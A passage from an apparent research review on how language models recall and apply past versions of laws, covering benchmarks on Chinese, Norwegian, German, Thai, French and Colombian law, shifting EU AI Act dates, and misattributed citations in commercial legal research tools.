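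When asked for Article 45 of the Advertising Law, DeepSeek-R1 recited the article correctly but then continued with penalties from Article 64, as though they were one provision. When asked for an article on foreigners with permanent residence, it invented a rule about foreigners stranded by natural disasters or equipment failure. It also refused some requests for public statutes on the grounds that the statutes were too recent, giving its training cutoff as July 2024 in one refusal and October 2023 in another.

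Renumbering adds another difficulty. Article 11 of China's 1989 Administrative Litigation Law listed the official acts that people can challenge in court, and the 2014 revision moved that list to Article 12. When asked for the 2017 text of Article 11, Doubao-1.5-Pro gave the 1989 text, even with web search on.

Recognizing a version of a law is much easier for models than reciting it. Huang and colleagues showed nine models provisions and asked whether each came from China's Civil Code or the statute the Code replaced. The models were right 88% to 100% of the time, although guessing would have been right half the time, and the researchers had chosen provisions that had changed substantially.

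### What the date in a CLAW question means

CLAW identifies each version of a law by a date, and its questions ask for the text "of" that date. In several cases this is the day the legislature passed the law rather than the day it took effect, which makes the question ambiguous. For example, an amendment to the Administrative Litigation Law passed on 27 June 2017 and took effect on 1 July. It added a fourth paragraph to Article 25, allowing prosecutors to sue officials who harm the public interest. CLAW treats that paragraph as part of the law of 27 June 2017, so the expected answer includes it. Someone who asks what the law said on that day should be told that Article 25 had only three paragraphs.

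CLAW therefore tests memory of a named version better than it tests memory of the law on a given day. Its test of version memory is also limited. The collection has 424 versions of 306 statutes, so at least 188 statutes appear in only one version, leaving no other version in the collection for a model to recite by mistake. Xu and colleagues do not report separate scores for older and newer versions, so the low overall scores could come mainly from weak memory of Chinese law in general.

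One of their own error reports contains a wrong version name. They attribute a recitation of the Civil Procedure Law to "the 1989 version", but no such version exists. The law dates from 1991 and replaced a trial version of 1982. (The Administrative Litigation Law is from 1989, which may explain the confusion.)

### Outdated values and values that never applied

A wrong answer about past law may give the rule from another year or one that was never law. Nicolaysen (2026), in *norregel*, distinguished these errors by asking models 880 questions about numbers in Norwegian law, such as benefit amounts, tax rates and age limits, each as of a stated date between 2001 and 2026. An answer counts as outdated if it matches an earlier value of the same provision. The tests took place in October 2026, and the models had no search tool.

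| Model | Correct | Outdated | Wrong | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.7% | 6.5% | 46.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.1% | 8.8% | 37.3% | 8.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.9% | 11.2% | 44.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.2% | 6.5% | 40.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.7% | 5.5% | 81.6% | 1.2% |

Most of Opus 5.5's wrong numbers were probably never the law. The model gave 57 values that were too old and 49 from a later period, but another 359 appeared nowhere in the provision's recorded history. A few of those may be genuine values from before the records begin. Some outdated answers also went unnoticed, because an earlier value equaled the correct one in 234 questions. Someone who checks only whether a rule has changed since the model's training would miss the values that were never law.

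Opus 5.5 did much better on percentages (70.8% correct) than on amounts in kroner (32.9%). This may be because many amounts change every year and have more digits to get wrong. A model that gets a benefit rate wrong may still describe the benefit correctly.

Nicolaysen also tested whether models give more outdated answers about values that took effect after their training cutoff. Across five models, the share of outdated answers was 17.8 percentage points higher for those values. But provisions with recent changes have more old values that a guess could match. When answers counted as outdated only if they matched the most recent different value, the gap shrank to 3.9 points and could be due to chance. Nicolaysen does not consider the effect robust.

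The models differed more clearly in how often they answered. Opus 4.5 gave no usable answer to 30 of the 36 questions about values from after the models' shared training cutoff of August 2025, while Opus 4.6 gave a number for 35. Users of Opus 4.6 would have had little warning that its answers were about a period after its training data ended.

### The moving dates of the EU AI Act

LexKairos assigns one effective date to each version, but the EU's AI Act, like the German act of 2024, has several, and some of those dates have changed. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the act as signed on 13 June 2024 and published on 12 July. The act entered into force on 1 August, but its obligations were to start applying in stages, the last in August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed that schedule. It appeared in the Official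 Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Rule | Applies from, under the 2024 text | Applies from, under the text since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | Not in the act | 2 December 2026 |
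| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The act's high-risk rules did not apply to a company that sold software for screening job applications in September 2026. Under the 2024 text, they would have applied from 2 August 2026, but the omnibus postponed them six days before that date. A model trained before the change would probably say they applied. However, 2 August 2026 is the correct answer if the question is what start date the act contained on 1 July 2026.

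Whether the rules cover the software depends on when it went on the market, as well as on the new start date of December 2027. If it is already on the market before then, the rules cover it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

Secondary sources can introduce errors. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, gives the new application dates correctly but lists 29 May as the date the Council and Parliament adopted the omnibus. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) places the Parliament's vote in June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. The omnibus's official title carries the date 8 July. "29 May" is probably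 a slip for 29 June, and a model that relied on the timeline would repeat it.

Even the official text can mislead a model about effective dates. The omnibus opens with recitals, introductory paragraphs that explain why the legislature acted. The first recital describes the old schedule in the present tense, with all rules applying by 2 August 2027. The omnibus postpones the last of the high-risk rules to 2 August 2028, but only forty points into Article 1. A model could therefore quote the recital accurately, cite the right regulation and still give a date that is a year too early.

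## Applying the wrong version of a law

A model can give the correct date of a rule change and still apply the wrong version of the rule to a case. A test question from Prior and colleagues is about a traffic stop in Germany on 3 March 2017, in which a police officer ordered a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver although a judge was on duty. At the time, section 81a of the German Code of Criminal Procedure allowed this only if waiting for the judge would endanger the investigation. An exception for certain traffic offences took effect on 24 August 2017.

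A model that works from the current text will identify the offence, find the right section and conclude that the order was lawful under the exception. Its only mistake is to apply an exception that did not yet exist in March.

Some questions about the stop, however, depend on law that took effect after it. Suppose the driver's trial was still open that autumn and the defence wanted the court to disregard the blood test. On 3 November 2017, the Higher Regional Court of Rostock held that the new rule also covers proceedings that were still open when it took effect. According to the case note *Geltung des Rückwirkungsverbots bei Verfahrensverstößen*, the ban on retroactive criminal law does not extend to procedural rules, which apply at once unless the legislature provides otherwise. *Wegfall des Richtervorbehalts*, a note from the German publisher IWW, lists two other courts that applied the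 new law. It adds that an authority withdrawing a driving licence after the change can also rely on a blood sample taken before it.

Whether an officer who orders such a sample commits assault is a separate question. It arose in another case, the Federal Constitutional Court's *2 BvR 2630/18* (2019), where the rule that the mildest law applies to a suspect was relevant. The right version therefore depends on the question as well as the date. Prior and colleagues ask only whether the order was lawful, so the old text governs.

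*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports a similar problem with the rules that determine which Korean companies count as small or medium-sized. Transitional provisions decide a noticeable share of those cases, so picking the version in force on the relevant day is not enough.

### A test built from Chinese judgments

Huang and colleagues built the largest test of this choice, TALD-Bench (temporal applicable-law determination). China's Civil Code replaced the Contract Law, the Property Law and several other statutes in 2021, but courts continued to apply the old statutes to older disputes. The benchmark contains 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. The courts cited the old statutes in half of them and the Code in the other half.

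A program extracted the facts and the plaintiff's claims from each judgment, and the models received only these. They had to identify the provisions that should apply to the case and give the full name of each law. The prompt included nothing about timing. The laws the court cited counted as the correct answer.

Huang and colleagues did four runs, each with a different random sample of 100 cases from each half. The main scores come from at most 800 judgments, less than 2% of the collection. That is enough to compare old and new law, because the standard errors are 0.03 or less.

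The score rewards a model only for naming the right provision in the right version:

$$\text{TALD} = \frac{|\{i \in C \cap M : m_i = c_i\}|}{|C \cup M|}$$

Here $C$ is the set of provisions the court applied and $M$ is the set the model named, regardless of version. For a provision $i$ in both sets, $c_i$ is the court's version and $m_i$ is the model's. The numerator counts the provisions whose versions match, and the denominator counts every provision in either set.

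Take an invented dispute over a loan and a guarantee from 2016:

| Rule | Court applied | Model named | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Contract Law | Contract Law | Yes |
| Guarantee | Security Law | Civil Code | No, wrong version |
| Property | Nothing | Property Law | No, not needed |

The model gets one match out of three, a score of 0.33. If it had named only the Civil Code's rules on contracts and guarantees, it would have found both relevant subjects but scored 0. The same answer would score 1 in a dispute from 2022 that the Code governs. An unnecessary law also lowers the score, so a score of 0.70 does not mean that the model chose the right version 70% of the time.

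### High scores on new law, low scores on old law

The table shows the results for nine models in their reasoning modes. The paper dates from autumn 2026, but these models are older.

| Model | Cases under new law | Cases under old law |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.701 | 0.237 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.730 | 0.148 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.843 | 0.135 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.800 | 0.093 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.746 | 0.092 |
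| GLM-4.7 | 0.787 | 0.080 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.798 | 0.028 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.765 | 0.020 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.820 | 0.014 |

A program that always cited the Civil Code would score 0 on the old-law cases and lose no points on the others. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to always citing it, and a test that used only recent disputes would have ranked the model second.

Huang and colleagues then sorted the errors by type. If a case required three laws and the model replaced two of them with the Code, the case added two-thirds of an error to the "old to new" type. These errors made up 69% to 94% of the total, depending on the model. The reverse error, citing an old statute where the Code governed, never exceeded 14%. In the remaining errors, the model cited no version of the required law.

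Newer-law bias is the tendency to apply the newer version of a law where an older one governs. The scoring slightly exaggerates this bias because it counts an answer that cites both versions as wrong, even though a lawyer who received that answer would at least know there were two versions to choose between.

### Do the models lack the knowledge?

The simplest explanation would be that the models don't know the old law or when it applies. Huang and colleagues tested these two possibilities separately.

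In the first test, described in the section on effective dates, the models could tell provisions of the Code from those of the older statutes at least 88% of the time. One question used a rule that lets the descendants of a child who died before the deceased inherit in that child's place. The old Succession Law gave this right only to those descendants, while the Civil Code extends it to the children of a brother or sister who died before the deceased.

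The second test had 16 questions about the Supreme People's Court's rules on the transition. One was about which law governs a dispute over events before the Code took effect when no exception applies, and the correct answer was the old law. Another was about a contract signed before the Code took effect, with a dispute over performance afterwards, and the correct answer was the Code. Every model scored above 0.80.

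Both tests are much easier than the main task. They offer two options, so guessing would get half the answers right, and the second test also states the decisive timing. In a real case, the model has to work out which event matters and then recall the relevant law without seeing its text. Recall is harder than recognition, and Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 could name the version in force on a given date only about 60% of the time. The two tests therefore show that the models know something about the old law, but they may still be unable to recall parts of it.

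### Does better reasoning help?

Another possible explanation is weak reasoning. If so, models that do well on hard reasoning tests should also do well on old-law cases. Huang and colleagues compared the models' old-law scores with their results on GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and LiveCodeBench (programming). They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order and around 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

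The correlations with old-law scores were only 0.15, 0.16 and 0.19, although the three reasoning tests agreed closely with one another. But the comparison covers just 13 combinations of model and reasoning setting, ten for LiveCodeBench, and one of them has a very large effect. Qwen3-30B in its non-reasoning mode has some of the lowest reasoning scores and the highest old-law score of the main experiments (0.292). Leaving it out and recalculating from the published scores gives a different picture:

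| Reasoning test | No hint, all settings | No hint, without Qwen3-30B non-reasoning | Strong hint, all settings | Strong hint, without Qwen3-30B non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

The last two columns are for prompts with a hint about timing, which the next part explains. Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability hardly matters unless the prompt includes a hint. If the one unusual configuration is excluded, the link with reasoning ability is already moderate with no hint, and the hint strengthens it much less. There are too few data points to be confident in either result.

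Letting the same model reason more had mixed effects. GPT-5.4 scored 0.021 on old law with reasoning off and 0.237 with reasoning set to high. DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-235B also improved, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed little. Qwen3-80B fell from 0.080 to 0.028 and Qwen3-30B from 0.292 to 0.020.

The small Qwen3-30B scores higher on old law when it doesn't reason, but it may just cite old statutes more often, whatever the facts. Huang and colleagues report no new-law score for that mode, so their results can't rule this out. The hints also lowered its score to 0.164, which would be odd if the model were already taking dates into account.

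### A reminder about timing

The most informative experiment changed only the instructions. The weak hint was to pay attention to the timing of events, the temporal effect of the law and retroactivity, but it included no rule for choosing a version. The strong hint added that new law normally does not apply retroactively and listed the main exceptions, such as new provisions that fill a gap or protect people better.

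| Model and setting | No hint | Weak hint | Strong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, low effort | 0.082 | 0.444 | 0.456 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.092 | 0.394 | 0.436 |
| GLM-4.7, reasoning | 0.080 | 0.337 | 0.435 |
| Qwen3-80B, reasoning | 0.028 | 0.386 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-80B, no reasoning | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.066 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 0.020 | 0.350 | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 0.292 | 0.264 | 0.164 |
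| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 0.014 | 0.113 | 0.156 |

These gains are the best evidence that the models have the necessary knowledge but fail to use it. The weak hint contains no law, so the models can't have learned any from it, yet GPT-5.4 at low effort did more than five times as well with it. Most models gained little more from the strong hint, which does state the rules. Huang and colleagues infer that the models default to the familiar Code without checking whether it applies.

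However, this evidence has a serious gap, because Huang and colleagues tested the hints only on old-law cases. Mentioning retroactivity suggests that an old law may be involved, and when every case in the sample involves one, any push towards old law raises the score. If the hints also led models to cite repealed statutes in new-law cases, part of the gain would come from models defaulting to old law rather than better judging which law applies. Running the same prompts on the new-law half would show whether this happens.

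The low scores come from the default prompt, in which a user describes a case and says nothing about timing. This is realistic, since many people don't know that the law has changed. A lawyer who does know can mention the change, which is probably worth doing with most reasoning models. The answer still won't be reliable, because even with a hint almost every score in this experiment stayed at about 0.5 or below, while the same models scored above 0.7 on new-law cases without any hint.

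### More uncertainty, better answers

Huang and colleagues also looked at what the hints do to a model's reasoning as it writes. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

The entropy is 0.06 when one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, and 0.69 when two tokens have 50% each. The researchers averaged the entropy over the places where a law's name or period of validity appeared in the reasoning.

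The researchers measured entropy in four models that they could run on their own computers, and both hints raised it in all four. In Qwen3-30B, the strong hint raised entropy from 0.32 to 0.46, while the old-law score rose from 0.02 to 0.45. This fits the idea that hints make a model reconsider a choice it would otherwise make automatically.

Higher entropy is weak evidence that a model compared two versions of a law, as Huang and colleagues partly acknowledge. A hint also changes what the model writes about, so the measured passages may differ in content as well as in certainty. Qwen3-80B had by far the highest entropy of the four models before any hint (1.15), yet scored only 0.05.

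With the weak hint, Qwen3-235B scored 0.33 through an online service and 0.52 on the researchers' computers, with the same prompts and settings. That gap is larger than many of the differences between models, so the models' exact ranking is not very reliable.

### How far the diagnosis holds

The correct answers come from the courts' citations, and courts make mistakes. Two legally trained team members checked about 1% of the judgments, but only for whether the program had extracted the text accurately, not whether the judge had chosen the right law. Some judgments may also involve exceptions that lawyers would disagree about. These problems could lower the highest achievable score, but they could hardly explain why Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.82 on one half and 0.014 on the other, unless Chinese courts had wrongly applied the old law in most of the old-law cases.

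Scores on old law remain low even after the hints, which is harder to reconcile with the diagnosis. If the models had everything they needed and only failed to use it, a reminder should bring these scores close to those on new law. The models could be misjudging which event determines the version that applies, or they could recall repealed statutes poorly, which would mean they do lack knowledge. Giving them the text of both versions and asking them to choose would help distinguish these explanations.

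A default preference for the Code seems to cause a large share of the errors. It is unclear how much of the rest is due to missing knowledge.

### Newer models

Huang and colleagues repeated the main test, without hints, on the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families. Every model still did worse on old law, but the gap had narrowed. The table compares each model's lowest reasoning setting with the setting that gave its best old-law score.

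| Model | Setting | New law | Old law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 0.788 | 0.124 | 0.456 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium | 0.682 | 0.410 | 0.546 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | None | 0.803 | 0.029 | 0.416 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Extra high | 0.614 | 0.360 | 0.487 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 0.703 | 0.314 | 0.509 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 0.717 | 0.323 | 0.520 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 0.768 | 0.043 | 0.406 |
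| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Extra high | 0.699 | 0.269 | 0.484 |

Reasoning clearly helps these models with old law, up to a point. GPT-5.6 Sol did best at medium effort and fell back to 0.329 at maximum effort. Three of the four models got worse on new law as they improved on old law. GPT-5.6 Luna gained 0.33 on old law and lost 0.19 on new law, so some of its improvement came from citing old statutes more often, including where they didn't apply. The averages still rose, so the models also got better at telling old-law cases from new-law ones. The hint experiments should be compared on both old and new law too.

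The paper has no results for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.1 Sol, both of which took the Thai test described in the section on missed provisions.

### The newest law or the most familiar one

TALD-Bench covers only one change of law, and it is an unusual one. The Civil Code was a major national event, and lawyers have written about it constantly since, so it is probably more prominent in the training data than the statutes it replaced. It is also newer, and the experiment can't show which of these differences leads the models to favor it.

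Other research on Chinese law suggests that familiarity matters. In the recitation test of *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, models did best on versions from 2021 and 2022 and worse on both older and newer ones. A tendency to apply the best-known version would produce newer-law bias in a case from 2016 and the opposite error, applying outdated law, after a recent amendment. A preference for the newest law they had seen would not explain the weaker results on older and newer versions equally well.

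*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines the opposite error. The benchmark tests whether models that predict case outcomes adjust their predictions when a statute changes. It includes 31 types of revision, which may alter who or what an offence covers, the conditions for it, or the sentence.

Newly revised laws often have no judgments to use as correct answers, so Han and colleagues used metamorphic testing, which checks whether a model's answers change in the way they should. For example, if a revision extends an offence to conduct that used to be legal, the prediction should change for a person who did that, but stay the same in cases where the revision is irrelevant to the facts.

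The five models that Han and colleagues tested were reliable when the outcome should stay the same and did much worse when it should change. Large language models adapted better only to changes in the sentence. All the models also did worse when the facts expressed a change indirectly instead of in the statute's own words, which led the researchers to suspect that the models match keywords.

*TW-LegalBench* (2026), a benchmark of Taiwanese law, describes the LawShift result as models falling back on outdated concepts from their training. That would be the reverse of newer-law bias, but the results don't establish it, because a model that matches keywords could also miss a revision without preferring the old law.

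A model is more likely to apply a new rule to events before it took effect if the change was well known before the model's training ended. If the change came after training, the model is more likely to apply the old rule to events after it was replaced. A stronger test would use a change from decades ago, with both versions long out of date when the models were trained, and would vary how much people had written about each.

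### Evidence from other countries

No study closely replicates TALD-Bench in another country. In Germany, Prior and colleagues found that models did significantly worse on older law only when they searched the web. The researchers describe their evidence for a bias within the models themselves as mixed.

In *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) asked eleven models 209 questions about amounts, rates and thresholds in past versions of the French tax code. On average, the models answered 3.0% correctly from memory, 2.7% when given the current text of the right article, and 99.1% when given the version in force at the relevant time.

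The low figures don't show how often models get past law wrong, because Cymbler and colleagues kept only questions that every model had failed in four attempts. With one exception, they also kept only questions whose answer no longer appears in the current text. They write in their introduction that a leading model asked for the standard corporate tax rate of 2018 (33⅓%) will reliably give today's 25%, but later explain that they left such headline rates out because leading models have memorized them. The experiment does show that models can read an old value correctly once they have the right text, and that the current text of the right article is not enough.

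A study of Thai law better measures how much using the wrong version matters. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models the facts of decided cases and the sections the court had relied on. The models received the text in force on the day of the decision in one setting and today's text in the other. Language models graded the answers from 0 to 10 under the rules of the Thai bar examination.

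In one case, a woman died without a spouse, children or living parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the section did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. The same model correctly rejected the claim when given the old text and allowed it when given the new one.

Using today's text lowered scores on a ten-point scale by an average of 0.25 points when the law had been amended and 0.79 when it had been repealed. Repealed laws often had no current text to provide. Where the law had not changed, the difference was 0.01. These losses are modest, but the models were already weak, and none averaged more than 5.8 even with the right text. The best model, Muse Glimmer 30B, lost the most when the law had been repealed (1.35 points).

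On amended law, scores fell by 0.45 points when the amendment changed the rule at issue and did not fall when it changed only the wording. Thailand's rule on dividing property after a divorce, for example, now refers to "each spouse" instead of the man and the woman, but it still requires an equal split. By contrast, a small edit to section 116 of the Bankruptcy Act narrowed its protection for people who bought in good faith before the bankruptcy petition. The amendment replaced a reference to "the two preceding sections" with a reference to section 115 alone, so the protection no longer covered buyers whose purchase a court revoked under section 114.

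Using the wrong version of a law often harmed the reasoning more than the result. For repealed law, 53.9% of answers reached the court's verdict with today's text, compared with 58.4% with the old text. Among the answers that reached it, the average grade was 3.88 with today's text and 4.83 with the old text. A user who checks only the conclusion may therefore miss that the legal basis is wrong. Checking the section number won't reveal the error either, because an amended section usually keeps its number.

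## Real sources cited for things they do not say

Misattribution means crediting a rule, holding, quotation or date to a real source that does not contain or support it. A model can do this even when it states the right rule in the right version, and a lawyer who needs proof can't use that answer. If the rule is also wrong, the real citation makes it look as if someone has checked it.

### Four ways a citation can fail

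The simplest failure is citing a source that does not exist. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had seven AI systems write long research reports on Chinese law. One report relied on a "Public Data Management Regulation", which looks official, but the researchers could not match it to any law or regulation. A search usually exposes a fabricated citation like this, although a genuine rule missing from the databases would fail the same check.

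A citation can also combine the name of one case with the volume and page of another. American lawyers cite a decision by its name and by the volume, series and page where it appears in print. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, asked ChatGPT models to draft legal documents, and one draft cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". That volume and page belong to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, so someone who searched a database for only "995 F.2d 348" would find a real decision.

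In other cases the name and number match, but the source does not support the claim. Another report in the Chinese test cited Article 186 of the Contract Law for the claim that a donor's general right to revoke gifts does not cover real estate given in a divorce agreement. That article lets donors revoke a gift until they transfer the property, except for notarized gifts and gifts that serve the public interest or a moral obligation. It does not mention divorce agreements, and on its own it suggests that the general right does cover such gifts.

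A source may also support the claim only for a different date or place. STARA made both mistakes in the unemployment survey, when it reported Michigan's expired benefit formula as current and twice cited the law of the wrong state. In these cases the model has read the source correctly, and the reader has to notice that it applies to another time or place. If the legislature has since replaced the text, the page may not show the change.

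One search is enough to find most invented sources, but finding misattribution requires reading the source, and models are not yet good at this. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, replaced correct citations in American court opinions with wrong ones and gave 14 model configurations the cited text. The configurations flagged at least 94% of citations to an unrelated case, but only 37% to 61% of citations to the wrong page of the right case. Verma left out statutes, where the equivalent error would be citing the wrong paragraph of the right act.

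### A test of the tools lawyers pay for

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic test of commercial legal research tools. It covered Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three use retrieval, which their makers had advertised as a cure for invented answers. LexisNexis promised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

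The test had 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice, and 70 depended on the jurisdiction or the date. Another 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a mistaken assumption. The researchers registered the questions publicly before running them, so they could not later pick the ones that made the products look bad. They pasted each question into the products between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. Another grader, who had only the written instructions, regraded 48 answers and agreed on 85% of them.

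The grading separated two properties that people often confuse. An answer is correct if it is factually right and relevant to the question. It is grounded if its key statements cite legal sources that support them and apply to the question. Suppose someone asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

| Answer | Correct? | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* | Yes | Grounded |
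| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a decision about police questioning | Yes | Misgrounded |
| Yes, citing nothing | Yes | Ungrounded |
| No | No | Not assessed |

Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded. Refusals and ungrounded answers count as incomplete, because they assert nothing false but leave the user without a source. The results were:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
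|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 19% |

(The paper also gives Westlaw's accuracy as 41%. The last figure in the table is the remainder after the other two.)

Ask Practical Law AI looks safer than Westlaw mainly because it so often gave no usable answer. It searches only guides written by Thomson Reuters's lawyers, not cases and statutes. Excluding incomplete answers, about half of its answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

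These figures combine false statements with true statements that cite the wrong source, so none of them is a rate of misattribution. A single error also fails a whole answer, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. The questions were meant to be hard, so the figures don't estimate how often the tools failed in everyday use.

Magesh and colleagues recorded when a tool had relied on an inapplicable authority, meaning one from the wrong jurisdiction, court or statute, or one that a later decision had overruled. This contributed to 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, 34% of Ask Practical Law AI's and 23% of Westlaw's. These answers made up between 6% and 8% of all questions for each tool, so the three were about equally prone to this type of error. Westlaw hallucinated more often overall, and its additional failures came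 mostly from faulty reasoning, often after it had found relevant documents.

Whether the advertising was false depends on how "hallucination" is defined. If only invented sources count, LexisNexis could say that its links opened real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that by this definition, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would also be free of hallucinations.

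The products have changed since spring 2024, and their answers, particularly those from Lexis+ AI, were already changing during the study. The 2026 test by Afane and colleagues shows that serious errors remained, but it graded only yes-or-no answers, so it can't show whether misattribution has become rarer. Unchecked output still reaches the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court examined filings by someone who admitted relying on a Westlaw AI tool for legal claims without checking them.

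### The missing bankruptcy paragraph

One of Westlaw's answers concerned Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure, which sets deadlines for disputes over whether a debt survives bankruptcy. The answer included the claim that a paragraph in the rules made these deadlines "jurisdictional", which would mean that a court has no power to hear a late case, even if the other side never objects.

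Rule 4007 is real, but it does not contain the paragraph the tool cited. The claim that the rule's deadlines are jurisdictional is probably also false, because the Supreme Court held in *Kontrick v. Ryan* (2004) that the deadlines under a related provision were not. Magesh and colleagues think the statement came from a 1996 bankruptcy court decision that the tool had retrieved.

If they are right, the tool presented one court's view as the text of the rules and left out the date. "A bankruptcy court treated these deadlines as jurisdictional in 1996" might have been a fair answer to a question about 1996, and a reader could have checked whether the view still held. Nothing in a supposed paragraph of the rules would prompt a reader to look for anything later.

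### The wrong statute, court or speaker

In other documented errors, a tool attributes a rule to the wrong statute or institution. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about deadlines under Bankruptcy Rule 4004, it described and cited a case about tax court deadlines, which come from a different federal statute. Westlaw's answer to another question stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court on federal law. No state court can do that, and the Nebraska decision did not mention the other case.

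Models also confuse what a court decided with what someone argued before it. Judgments usually set out the parties' arguments at length before accepting or rejecting them, so a rule stated clearly in a judgment may not be the court's view. One Westlaw answer wrongly described a federal appeals court as having found a sentencing provision unconstitutional, when the court had rejected the defendant's argument that it was. Another Westlaw answer credited a court with recognizing players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, when the court had only described an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game.

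Li, Xie and colleagues found the same confusion in a model's report on Chinese law. The model cited a real appeal judgment about a family property agreement and wrote that the court had treated one clause as a gift contract. One party had argued this, but the court rejected the argument because the clause could not be separated from the rest of the agreement. The judgment used the phrase "gift contract dispute" to name the type of case, which may have misled the model.

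A cited decision can even contain the exact rule a model describes but show that the rule is invalid. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law that made unauthorized camping on state land an offence, and it cited *Byrd v. State* (2023). The Missouri Supreme Court discussed that law in the decision but also struck it down, which Lexis+ AI did not mention. A reader who searched the decision for "camping" would find text that seemed to confirm the answer.

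### How often models cite the wrong provision

The best count comes from Colombia. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put questions to 15 models that had no search tools. A model judge then examined 5,140 numbered legal sources that the models had cited in their answers to 350 questions:

| Cited source | Share |
|---|---|
| Real, and supports the claim | 53.2% |
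| Real, but does not support the claim | 45.2% |
| Does not exist | 1.6% |

For every source they invented, the models cited 28 real ones for claims those sources did not support. A program that checked only whether each source existed would have caught about 3% of the bad citations.

GPT-5.4 cited the right source 90.3% of the time, and Nemotron 49B, an open-weight model from NVIDIA, 23.1%. But GPT-5.4 also graded the answers. It graded the overall quality of its own answers more harshly than that of other models' answers, which is somewhat reassuring. It may still have missed errors in its own citations, because a model that has learned the wrong article for a rule may make the same mistake when it grades.

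The overall result is more reliable. A legal expert and two students checked the cited sources in a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge in 91% of cases on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation. In the other 9%, the judge had missed a bad citation, so the true share of bad citations could be higher.

Manrique and colleagues do not report how many of the wrong citations had the wrong statute, article or year. Their hardest questions suggest that article numbers are a particular weakness. Four of the ten hardest free-text questions asked for an article of Colombia's 2022 conciliation statute, and the models averaged about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. (At least one of these questions, as printed, asks for an article of "the law" without naming the law, so the models may not deserve all the blame.)

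The Chinese reports scored much better. The seven systems averaged between 0.88 and 0.96 out of 1 on whether a cited law supported the claim. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which gives half marks for partial support and full marks where the judge lacked the information to decide. Some of the systems could also search. The two studies are too different to give a general rate of misattribution.

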